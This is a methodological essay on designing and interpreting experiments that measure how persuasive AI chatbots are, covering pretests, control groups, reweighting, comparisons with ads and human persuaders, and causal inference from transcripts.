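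Afterwards, participants could sign the petition. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organization and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The difference between the experiments doesn't measure progress in AI, because the researchers also changed the models' instructions and some of the petitions.

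In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of £0.50 to £4, and those who had talked with the persuasive AI also gave £0.08 more of it to the organization. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise more money for the organization. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer significant without the child poverty petition. Participants could then redirect the money they had raised to another charity, and the persuasive conversation made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organization. In the second experiment, everyone had £0.25 to allocate, and the conversation raised the share who gave it to the organization by 6.1 percentage points.

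These are small sacrifices, and the researchers point out that the results may not extend to more demanding behavior such as getting vaccinated. But signing a real petition by name is a bigger step than answering a survey question, and a conversation of a few minutes clearly made people more likely to do it.

### Whether attitudes predict actions

The same experiments tested whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also led to the most signatures. The first had 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five AI models with three types of instructions. Across these, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero. The researchers conclude that studies measuring only attitudes may be a poor guide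 to behavior.

These correlations are weak evidence because they come from so few conditions. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. The second interval ranges from a fairly strong negative correlation to a very strong positive one.

A correlation is also hard to detect when one of the two quantities barely varies. In the second experiment, the effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so a signing rate could easily be off by 1.5 points by chance. Even if all eight strategies were equally effective, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 4 points between the best and the worst.

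Noise of this kind pulls the observed correlation toward zero:

Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the attitude effects × reliability of the action effects)

Reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that is real. The researchers' test for differences in signing gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.4. The statistic would average about 7 if the strategies were equally effective, so roughly 7/22.4, or 31%, of the variation in the signing effects is noise, and their reliability is about 0.69. Even if the attitude effects contained no noise, a true correlation of 0.9 would show up as about 0.75, which is inside the interval from −0.60 to 0.79. The first experiment's estimates are even noisier because it had only around 430 people in each condition.

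The results for one strategy are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts and evidence about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SDs, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasive instructions. But it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. In the second experiment, the strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16 points compared with an average of 20 for the other strategies. The researchers planned this comparison in advance for the second experiment, and it pools data from thousands of people rather than relying on a handful of points on a graph.

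People's reports of how much they had learned show the same pattern. Across conditions, these reports correlated strongly with the effects on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The correlations with attitudes show that some ratings can predict which conversations change attitudes, at least when people rate learning rather than persuasiveness. The correlations with signing have the same weakness as the others with signing.

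Older research points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behavior in 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation between messages. The relative effectiveness of the messages was "strikingly similar" across the three outcomes, and intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. The petition study cites this review as a sign that effects on attitudes and behavior don't always correspond, although O'Keefe's main finding is that they usually do. The review covers far more studies, but O'Keefe and Hoeken also found that most choices about messages make little difference to any outcome. If so, the outcomes will look similar partly because all the differences are small. The review also predates persuasive conversations with modern AI, which can fit many more facts into a few minutes than an advertisement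 can.

The results also depend on which action researchers measure. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition than reading flashcards did, but it didn't significantly increase donations. In the personal finance experiments, it led more people to invest their own bonus, but not to ask for professional advice. In the health experiments, it had some effects on which of two food supplements people preferred, but none on whether they would pay for a trial or see an adviser. The changes in preference may still have been more than superficial, because the AI argued for one supplement over the other, and someone can switch preference without becoming keener to buy either.

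### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* explains its results by distinguishing persuasion from mobilization. In an exploratory analysis, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who had. Facts may work well for changing an opponent's mind, but someone who already agrees may only need a push to act. The paper tested whether a ceiling effect explained the pattern and concluded that it didn't.

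If they are right, a study that measures only attitudes will miss much of what a campaign could do with AI. A supporter who rates a petition 7 out of 7 before and after the conversation adds nothing to the measured effect on attitudes, even if the conversation led them to sign.

However, the pattern could appear even if attitudes and actions respond to the same psychological process. Suppose people sign only when their support reaches 6 out of 7. Moving an opponent from 2 to 4 changes their attitude a lot but produces no signature, while moving a supporter from 5.5 to 6 changes their attitude only slightly but produces one. A strategy that mostly moves opponents would then have a large effect on attitudes and little effect on signing, even though both depend on the same underlying support. If this explanation is right, the opponents might sign after further persuasion, but if action needs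 a different kind of push, giving them more facts would do little. Experiments could test this by continuing the conversations with opponents over several sessions and checking whether they eventually sign.

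## Asking for opinions before and after the treatment

Researchers can ask for people's opinions only after the treatment, or also beforehand, in a pretest. In a post-only design, they randomly assign people to treatment or control and compare the two groups' answers afterwards. In a pretest–posttest design with a control group, they do the same but also ask for everyone's opinion beforehand. In a plain before–after design, everyone gets the treatment, and the researchers subtract the average answer before it from the average answer after it.

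This is how each design would turn out with the 2,000 people in the invented example, whose ratings had an SD of 30 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers.

| Design | Calculation | Estimate | SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-only | 58 − 51 | 7 points | 1.34 points |
| Pretest and control group | 58 − 51, adjusted for first answers | 7 points | 0.80 points |
| Before–after, no control group | 58 − 50 | 8 points | 0.42 points |

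Comparing the treatment group with a control group gives a valid estimate of the persuasive effect, with or without a pretest. The before–after design measures the persuasive effect plus everything else that changed between the two answers. Those other changes account for the extra 1 point here, and researchers couldn't separate them from the persuasive effect without a control group.

The before–after design also has the smallest standard error, because it compares people with themselves and has no second group to add noise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.2 to 8.8 points. If the true effect is 7, the interval excludes it, and recruiting more people would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

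### How much precision a pretest adds

Most of the spread in the final ratings existed before anyone talked to the chatbot. Researchers can remove some of this spread by subtracting a fraction b of each person's first rating from their second. If the ratings have the same SD (σ) both times and a correlation of ρ, then

Remaining variance = σ²(1 − 2bρ + b²)

Ignoring the pretest means setting b to 0, which leaves the full variance, σ². Setting b to 1 gives the change score, the second rating minus the first, and leaves 2(1 − ρ)σ². A regression that includes the first rating as a covariate sets b to ρ, the value that leaves the least variance, (1 − ρ²)σ².

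With 1,000 people per group, the standard errors are

- Post-only: √(2 × 900/1,000) ≈ 1.34 points
- Change scores: √(2 × 0.40 × 900/1,000) ≈ 0.85 points
- Regression: √(2 × 0.36 × 900/1,000) ≈ 0.80 points

The regression narrows the confidence interval for the 7-point effect from 4.4–9.6 to 5.4–8.6. A study that asked for opinions only after the treatment would need about 5,600 people to get an interval that narrow.

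The gain depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between answers | Post-only SE | Change-score SE | Regression SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

When the correlation between the two answers is below 0.5, change scores are less precise than ignoring the pretest, because subtracting a first answer that barely predicts the second mostly adds noise. The regression subtracts only as much of the first answer as is useful, so it is at least as precise as change scores at any correlation. Low correlations are most likely when people have no settled opinion or when the study relies on a single coarse question. Change scores therefore probably work worst on obscure issues, which also leave the most room for persuasion.

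Some researchers go further and put every participant through both the treatment and the control condition, asking for an answer after each. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this can bias the estimate if the first condition still affects people during the second. Suppose the chatbot's 7-point effect lasts for the whole survey. People who had the persuasive chat first are still 7 points higher after the neutral one, so in the second round they no longer differ from people who have just had the persuasive chat. Averaging the two rounds gives 3.5 points, half the true effect. The design works better for comparing two wordings of a question than for testing a conversation meant to change people's minds.

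### Whether the pretest changes the effect

Many researchers have avoided pretests because they fear that asking for an opinion beforehand changes how people respond to the treatment. Someone who has just rated a policy may feel pressure to stay consistent and resist the chatbot's arguments. The question may also make people think about the topic before the conversation begins, or hint at the study's purpose. These effects could work in different directions, since people who guess the purpose might change their answers more to please the researcher.

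A pretest that raises everyone's later rating by 2 points doesn't bias the estimated effect, because the difference between treatment and control stays the same. The pretest biases the estimate only if it changes how persuasive the chatbot is, which researchers call pretest sensitization.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six experiments, two with students and four with online volunteers. They randomly assigned people to different designs. When they combined the six experiments, they found no significant difference in the effects, but repeated measurements made the estimates much more precise. They calculated that an experiment that needed about 1,000 people without a pretest would need only 200 to 600 with repeated measurements. They recommended such designs "whenever possible". Liu and Zhang report a count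 of at least 83 peer-reviewed studies that cited the paper within four years to justify using one.

In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a replication with nearly ten times as many observations and found that asking twice does reduce the effect. Their 13,163 participants were US adults from two commercial panels, Prolific and Lucid, and from AmeriSpeak, which recruits people at random instead of letting them sign up. Everyone took part in six short experiments, two of which, chosen at random, asked for an opinion only once.

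In one experiment, the treatment group learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. Among Prolific users, this raised support for foreign aid spending by 11.1% of the scale's length without a pretest and by 6.8% with one. Across the six experiments and three samples, the effect was smaller with repeated measurements in 16 of 18 comparisons. The average reduction was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 29%. It was 21% in the three experiments that had separate treatment and control groups, as most persuasion studies do. In those three, repeated measurements also reduced the standard errors by 31% to 48%, in line with the 40% in the invented example.

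The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because six experiments with far fewer people could easily have missed a reduction of this size. The 2026 version of the replication, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, also reports consistently smaller effects and still largely recommends repeated measurements.

Consistency pressure is a plausible reason for the reduction, but the evidence for it is mixed. Clifford and colleagues argued that people can't easily stay consistent with an answer they don't remember. In the replication, half of the people whose answers had changed said their opinion was the same as before, and another 11% thought it had moved in the opposite direction. Jordan and colleagues found that the effect shrank by 54% among people who correctly described whether they had changed, and by only 2% among the rest. This fits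 the idea that people who remember their first answer stick to it. But the researchers sorted people by a question asked after the treatment, and the treatment itself affected who answered correctly, so the comparison is no longer randomized.

These experiments used brief messages and changes of wording, so the reduction may differ for a nine-minute conversation with an AI. In the *Levers* study, participants also explained their first rating in their own words, which may have made the rating easier to remember. As a rough guide, if the 20% reduction applied there, the average effect of 9.4 percentage points on the scale would have been nearly 12 without a pretest.

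The extra precision from a pretest is more likely to outweigh the bias when the effect or the study is small. In the invented example, a 20% reduction would take 1.4 points off a true effect of 7. Combined with the SE of 0.80, this gives a typical error of √(1.4² + 0.80²) ≈ 1.6 points, which is worse than the 1.34 points of the post-only design. With 500 participants instead of 2,000, the typical error would be 2.1 points with a pretest and 2.7 without. A pretest is also a good choice for comparing two AI models. If one is 2 points more persuasive than the other, a 20% reduction shrinks the gap by only 0.4 points, while the gain in precision stays the same.

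### Testing for sensitization and reducing it

The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed the direct test in 1949. Researchers randomly assign people to treatment or control and, separately, to take a pretest or not, which makes four groups. These are invented average ratings after the conversation.

| | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral chat | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pretest | 58 | 51 | 7 points |
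| Without pretest | 59 | 50 | 9 points |

The pretest alone raised ratings by 1 point, which is the difference between the two neutral-chat groups. It also made the chatbot 2 points less persuasive, which is the difference between the chatbot's effect with the pretest and its effect without it.

The drawback is that a difference between two effects is hard to estimate. If the 2,000 people were split evenly among the four groups, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, even with the best use of the pretest. Reliably detecting a 20% reduction in a 7-point effect would take nearly 40,000 people. A single study that finds no significant sensitization is therefore weak evidence that there isn't any. The replication's three experiments with control groups were in effect Solomon designs, and the researchers could measure the reduction precisely only by combining many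 comparisons.

A common compromise is to ask for the first opinion several days before the treatment, in a separate survey with questions on other topics. People are then less likely to remember their answer or connect it with the conversation. Researchers should randomly assign people only once they return for the second survey. That way, people who don't return make the sample less representative but can't make the treatment and control groups differ.

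Opinions also drift over several days, which lowers the correlation between the answers before and after the treatment. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the standard error in the example would rise from 0.80 to 0.96 points, still well below the 1.34 points of a study that asks only afterward.

Putting more questions between the two measurements within one survey doesn't seem to help. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the number of questions, and each additional one, if anything, made the effect smaller, by about 1.4% of its average size. They are cautious about this slight trend because people with a longer gap had also gone through more of the other experiments. Every participant gave both answers in the same survey, so the result doesn't show whether a gap of several days would help.

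### Why extreme answers become milder

Suppose a chatbot argues against a policy, and researchers recruit only supporters, whose first ratings average 75 in a population that averages 50. If the supporters answer again without any persuasion, their expected average is

50 + 0.8 × (75 − 50) = 70

This is called regression to the mean. Some of the 75s and 90s came from firm supporters, but others were partly due to the error in any single answer. Choosing people for their high ratings also selects for upward errors, which mostly disappear by the second answer.

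If the supporters' average falls from 75 to 63 after they talk with the chatbot, a before–after comparison gives an effect of 12 points. But a control group of supporters, selected by the same first question, would fall to about 70 without the chatbot, so the persuasive effect is only about 7 points. A control group drawn from the whole population wouldn't reveal this fall of about 5 points, because its average would stay near 50. The safest order is to ask for the first opinion, select the supporters and then randomly assign them to treatment or control.

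The problem is worse when the AI argues against whatever each person already thinks. Supporters drift down from 75 to 70, and opponents drift up from 25 to 30. Both shifts look like persuasion because the AI argued for lower ratings in the first group and higher ratings in the second, although they would cancel out in the average rating across all participants. In the experiment where Chen and colleagues assigned chatbots to oppose people's initial views, a placebo group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. The same drift should occur in that group, so comparing people with similar first answers across the chatbot and placebo groups removes it.

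Regression to the mean also complicates counts of people who change sides. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an election study by Lin and colleagues, a referee pointed out that moving from 100 to 98 means little and asked for an analysis of people who had crossed the midpoint. This is a sensible request, and the analysis requires a pretest. But if ratings follow a bell curve centered on 50 and people's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 20% of people will cross the midpoint without any persuasion, half in each direction. A study that reports 15% of opponents becoming supporters after talking with an AI therefore also has to report the figure for opponents in the control group, which would be about 20% under these assumptions.

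## Choosing what the AI is compared with

A persuasive effect is a difference between two groups, so its size and even its direction depend on what the comparison group did. Suppose people who talk with a chatbot about a policy then rate the policy 58 on average, and the researchers also run four comparison groups.

| What the comparison group did | Average rating afterwards | Chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|
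| Chatted with an AI about dogs | 51 | 7 points |
| Read a short message arguing for the policy | 55 | 3 points |
| Watched a campaign advertisement for the policy | 57 | 1 point |
| Talked with a skilled human persuader | 59 | −1 point |

One researcher could report that the chatbot changes minds and another that it is less persuasive than a person, and both would be right.

*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) likens this choice to choosing the control in a drug trial. Researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment, because that is what patients would otherwise receive. A drug that works better than a placebo may still be no better than the existing treatment. For a political chatbot, the equivalent of the existing treatment is whatever the campaign would have done otherwise, which could be an email, an advertisement, a visit from a canvasser or nothing.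 Tappin interprets the evidence up to mid-2026 as showing that recent chatbots have a large effect compared with no persuasion and a smaller one compared with persuasive text, while comparisons with video advertisements give mixed results.

### Controls that don't try to persuade

The simplest control group does nothing between the two sets of questions. The difference between the groups then includes the effect of everything about the conversation, including the arguments, the time it took and people's reaction to using a chatbot. Showing the control group an unrelated video accounts for some of the time. An active control, in which people chat with an AI about a neutral topic, also matches the typing, the waiting and the novelty, so the remaining difference is mostly the effect of discussing the policy with an AI that is trying to persuade them.

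An active control also makes people in both groups about equally likely to finish. In the August 2025 experiment from the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the placebo group could move on after 30 seconds, while a chat could last 500 seconds. Between 1.4% and 2.0% of the people assigned to each chatbot never gave a final answer, compared with 0.25% of the placebo group. This difference in dropout between treatment and control is called differential attrition. It biases the result if people quit because the chatbot is failing to persuade them. Here it could have changed the estimates by about 2 percentage points at most, which is small compared with effects of 13.6 and 20.3 points.

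The choice among these controls probably matters little when the outcome is an opinion about a policy, because neither a blank page nor a chat about dogs gives people a reason to change their minds about the minimum wage. The choice matters more for outcomes that a pleasant conversation could affect by itself, such as trust in AI or willingness to donate.

Even an active control can't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of thinking about the policy for ten minutes. To separate them, researchers would need a control group in which the AI asks people about the policy without taking a side.

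Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024) used an unusual control. The main experiment tested claims about emerging issues, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions. In the control condition, people rated their agreement with indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, before and after reading AI-written arguments against them. Anthropic wanted to measure rating changes caused by inattention, response biases or random noise. The average change was close to zero, and Anthropic concluded that the control had worked.

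This control was weak because people are certain about the freezing point of water, so their ratings were unlikely to change. Someone unsure about AI companions might give a different answer the second time even without reading an argument. A better control group would have rated the same claims as the treatment group twice and read something unrelated in between.

### Conversations and written messages

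Comparing a conversation with a static message on the same issue shows whether the conversation adds to the persuasive effect. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some people a 200-word persuasive message written by a model instead of a conversation with it. The conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 percentage points on the 0–100 scale for GPT-4o and by 3.60 for GPT-4.5. The paper reports these advantages as 41% and 52% of the static messages' effects, which were 6.1 and 6.9 points. The 41% doesn't match the other figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but the advantage is substantial either way.

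Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with the ordinary version of GPT-4.5 to static messages that the same version had written. To keep the comparison fair, they left out conversations with a version that had extra help choosing persuasive replies.

The amount of material still differed, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and most people can read 200 words in about a minute. The AI's advantage could come from answering each person's objections or simply from showing people more arguments. Comparing the AI with a static text that is as long as a typical conversation and makes the same number of factual claims would help separate these explanations. The existing comparison is still the useful one for a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a short message.

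### Videos and campaign advertisements

Many studies of persuasive conversations with AI have no human comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that such studies can't show whether chatbots are a new threat to democracy, because campaigns already persuade people by other means.

Their first experiment, with 5,198 people, had four groups:

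- a placebo group, which watched an unrelated video
- a group that watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants
- a group that talked with a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy and said it was an AI
- a group that talked with the same chatbot, which said it was a human

The researchers chose the video because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study. The video raised support by 0.349 points on the index of three statements, compared with 0.363 for the chatbot. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.601).

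A three-minute video is much longer than a typical campaign advertisement, so it may make human persuasion look stronger than it usually is. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, therefore used real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did no better than the advertisements. Support differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points in either direction, which rules out a large advantage for the chatbot.

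The result was different in the 2026 benchmark, where the newer models were more persuasive than a video. In the benchmark's August 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues also tested a 43-second video arguing for in-state tuition. On the yes-or-no measure, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the newer models raised it by an average of 20.3, a 50% larger effect. On the full five-point scale, the models' effect was 37% larger, at 0.569 points compared with 0.415 for the video.

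The researchers conclude that newer models have overtaken campaign advertisements, but the chatbots' instructions also changed. In 2025, the instructions drew on training materials for doorstep canvassers and told the chatbot to listen, build rapport and use simple language. The newer models were told either just to persuade or to persuade with information. The chatbots' typical output per conversation rose from 281 words in the 2025 advertisement experiment to 614. In the *Levers* study, a canvassing strategy that began by listening to people's views did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Better instructions could therefore explain part of the improvement. The comparison also used only one video on one issue, and a stronger advertisement might have matched the chatbots.

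### Borrowing a comparison from another study

The same experiment was supposed to compare chatbots with an advertisement opposing a minimum wage increase. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the experiment could not make this comparison. The researchers moved the people who had seen the blank page into the placebo group, which was reasonable because the computer had assigned them at random and they had seen nothing persuasive.

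The researchers instead used a result from their 2025 paper, in which an advertisement had raised opposition to the higher wage by 9.7 percentage points. The people in that study differed slightly from the new participants. For example, 57% were women, compared with 62% in the new study, and the average age was 41.0 instead of 39.7. The researchers therefore reweighted the old results to estimate how the advertisement would have affected the new participants.

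As a simplified example of reweighting, suppose an advertisement moves Republicans by 12 percentage points and Democrats by 4. In an old study where 60% of participants are Republicans and the rest are Democrats, the average effect is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 points. If only 30% of participants in the new study are Republicans, each Republican in the old study gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and each Democrat gets 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The weighted average effect is then 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 points.

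With many characteristics, researchers can estimate the probability p that someone with a given profile belongs to the new study rather than the old one, and use p/(1 − p) as the weight. A Hájek estimator, the type that Chen and colleagues used, divides by the total weight in each group:

Effect = (Σwy/Σw among people who saw the advertisement) − (Σwy/Σw in the placebo group)

Here w is a person's weight and y is their answer, coded as 1 if they take the advertisement's side and 0 if they don't.

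The method assumes that two samples matched on the measured characteristics would respond to the advertisement in the same way. It also assumes that the old study included enough people of every type found in the new one, and that nothing relevant, such as news about wages or the wording of the question, changed between the studies. Chen and colleagues matched the samples on ten characteristics, including age, ideology, party and views on gun rights. They did not match them on people's starting opinions on the minimum wage, which probably strongly affect whether an advertisement can change their minds.

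Reweighting cut the advertisement's estimated effect from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points, a surprisingly large change for two samples that were so similar. The standard error also fell by half, from 1.6 to 0.8, although weighting people unequally usually makes an estimate less precise. These changes are reasons to check whether the conclusion depends on the adjustment. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points (SE 0.7), larger than both estimates for the advertisement.

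| Estimate for the advertisement | Chatbots' advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original (9.7) | 3.9 percentage points | 0.5 to 7.3 |
| Reweighted (5.9) | 7.7 percentage points | 5.6 to 9.8 |

The chatbots beat the advertisement in both rows, but without the reweighting their advantage is half as large and could be close to zero. In neither row were people randomly assigned to the advertisement or the chatbots, because the two groups took part in different studies. The follow-up experiment in November 2025 also had no advertisement, so the benchmark doesn't directly compare its newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one.

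### AI against human persuaders

In a 2024 study, Anthropic found no significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments written by its best model, Claude 3 Opus, and arguments written by people. However, the human writers were ordinary participants competing for a bonus, and Anthropic acknowledged that experts might have done better. Akbulut and colleagues report that later studies compared AI with more motivated people, including political consultants.

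*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most demanding comparison so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at the time, or a control chat with an AI about a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten stances on British policy. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to argue using information.

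The human persuaders came from several groups:

- Random laypeople were ordinary Prolific users.
- Selected laypeople were the best performers in a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 Prolific users.
- Professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions.

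Most of the debaters later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Pay | Effect | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | None | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
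| Selected laypeople (87) | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers (19) | 7 days' notice | £140 an hour, prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters (43) | As above, plus 8 hours' coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes | 9.7 | 4.1 |

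Effects and advantages are in percentage points on the 0–100 scale. The four best persuaders in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The payment for each conversation depended on how persuasive the person was compared with the AI.

All of the AI's advantages are statistically significant. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results (+1.0 point, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The last two rows of the table may understate the benefit of coaching, because the figure of 4.6 pools the AI's results from several experiments. Compared only with the AI in their own experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 behind afterwards.

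In the first two experiments, even the highest estimated effect for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some would have switched sides without any persuasion, but that should affect all of these percentages about equally.

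### What makes a human comparison fair

The choice of issue can favor either the AI or the people it is compared with. The canvassers, whose job is raising money, had to argue for ten stances that the debaters had chosen. The fourth experiment gave the canvassers a task closer to their usual work. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Unfamiliar subjects are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the canvassers were still working in text.

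Communicating by text probably puts canvassers at more of a disadvantage than debaters or laypeople. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, where tone of voice and rapport may help them, while text is the natural medium for a language model. The conversations were also between strangers, so the results don't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or doctor the person already trusts.

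Everyone in the experiments had up to ten turns, but the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed and shortened the AI's replies to match, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The original comparison is still fair for predicting what happens when a campaign replaces people with AI, because the AI's speed would be an advantage there too. But it is weak evidence that the AI makes better arguments when its replies are as short as a person's.

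Some rules slowed the human persuaders further. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, although a campaign volunteer outside the experiment could paste in prepared answers. People also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The AI had another advantage because its instructions used the most effective strategy from the *Levers* study. The human persuaders had no feedback on how much they had changed anyone's views until the coaching sessions.

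Motivation is the easiest of these conditions to judge. A £10 bonus for the top 10% gives most people little reason to try hard, and with only that incentive, researchers could have mistaken low effort for low ability. The larger prizes and payments make low effort a poor explanation for the debaters' results.

### AI-written text and the belief that one is talking with an AI

When people know who they are talking with, a comparison between an AI and a human changes both who writes the words and who people believe is writing them. Researchers can separate the effects of these two changes by varying each independently, as in this invented example of persuasive effects on a 100-point scale.

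| | People believe it is an AI | People believe it is a human |
|---|---|---|
| An AI writes the replies | 8 points | 6 points |
| A human writes the replies | 5 points | 3 points |

When people know whether they are dealing with an AI or a human, the AI is more persuasive by 5 points. Of this, 3 points come from the text and 2 from people's belief about which one produced it. The drawback of this design is that researchers have to mislead the people in two of the four groups.

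Some studies keep the source of the text the same and vary only what participants believe the source is. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was as persuasive when it called itself a human as when it called itself an AI, with an estimated difference of 0.00 scale points (SE 0.033). The confidence interval extends about 0.065 points in either direction, or 18% of the chatbot's total effect.

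*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports a different result. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, which may be why they saw less point in arguing with it.

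The topics may explain the disagreement, since people have more reason to defend their views on immigration than on when to exercise. Some participants also may not have believed the chatbot when it said it was human. If most people in both groups thought they were talking with an AI, the label would make no difference, even if believing that they were talking with an AI strongly affected how persuaded they were.

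In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI, but a reply of nearly 300 words in under a second is a strong hint. If Tomaino's result extends to political issues, part of the AI's advantage may have come from people recognizing it and arguing less. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought their partner was, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

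## Keeping track of a treatment the AI writes as it goes

No two people who talk with a chatbot have the same conversation, whereas a campaign advertisement is the same for everyone who watches it. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median conversation had 68 words from the participant and 757 from the chatbot, but the participant's words influenced what the chatbot wrote.

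*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of an experiment on incivility. A therapist and an internet troll both talk with a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. The researchers assign both people to the uncivil condition, but only the troll has a very uncivil conversation.

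In such a study, researchers randomize the model and its instructions. Fresh and Shin call this combination a policy, meaning the rule that turns the conversation so far into the AI's next reply. Random assignment shows how the policy as a whole affects people's opinions, but not which part of the conversation, such as its tone or facts, was responsible.

### One instruction changes many things

A treatment is bundled when several features that could affect persuasion change together. The instruction to use facts and evidence in the *Levers* study is an example. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. But the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, and the replies may also have become longer or less personal. The instruction's 2.3-point advantage over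 a plain request to be persuasive is the combined effect of all these changes.

*The Confounder Trap* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written texts. Changing one feature that readers notice, while keeping the rest of the text the same, can have a different effect from assigning people a text with a different label, such as "information". A campaign choosing between two sets of instructions only needs to know their overall effects, but a researcher who concludes that facts persuade people needs to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of everything else that differs between the texts.

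Hackenburg and colleagues tested one part of the bundle, inaccuracy, by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The change raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points compared with the standard information instruction but did not significantly change persuasion (−0.7 points, p = 0.157). The result is some evidence that inaccuracy wasn't what made the information instruction work, although the test changed accuracy only slightly.

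### Why transcripts can mislead

When researchers search thousands of transcripts for what the persuasive conversations had in common, the features they find may not be what persuaded people, because participants influence both what the transcript contains and how much their views change.

Suppose everyone talks with the same chatbot under the same instructions. Curious people ask many questions, receive 20 factual claims and move by 10 points. Guarded people give one-word answers, receive 8 claims and move by 4 points. This difference doesn't establish that each additional claim adds half a point, because curious people might have moved by 10 points even if they had heard only 8 claims.

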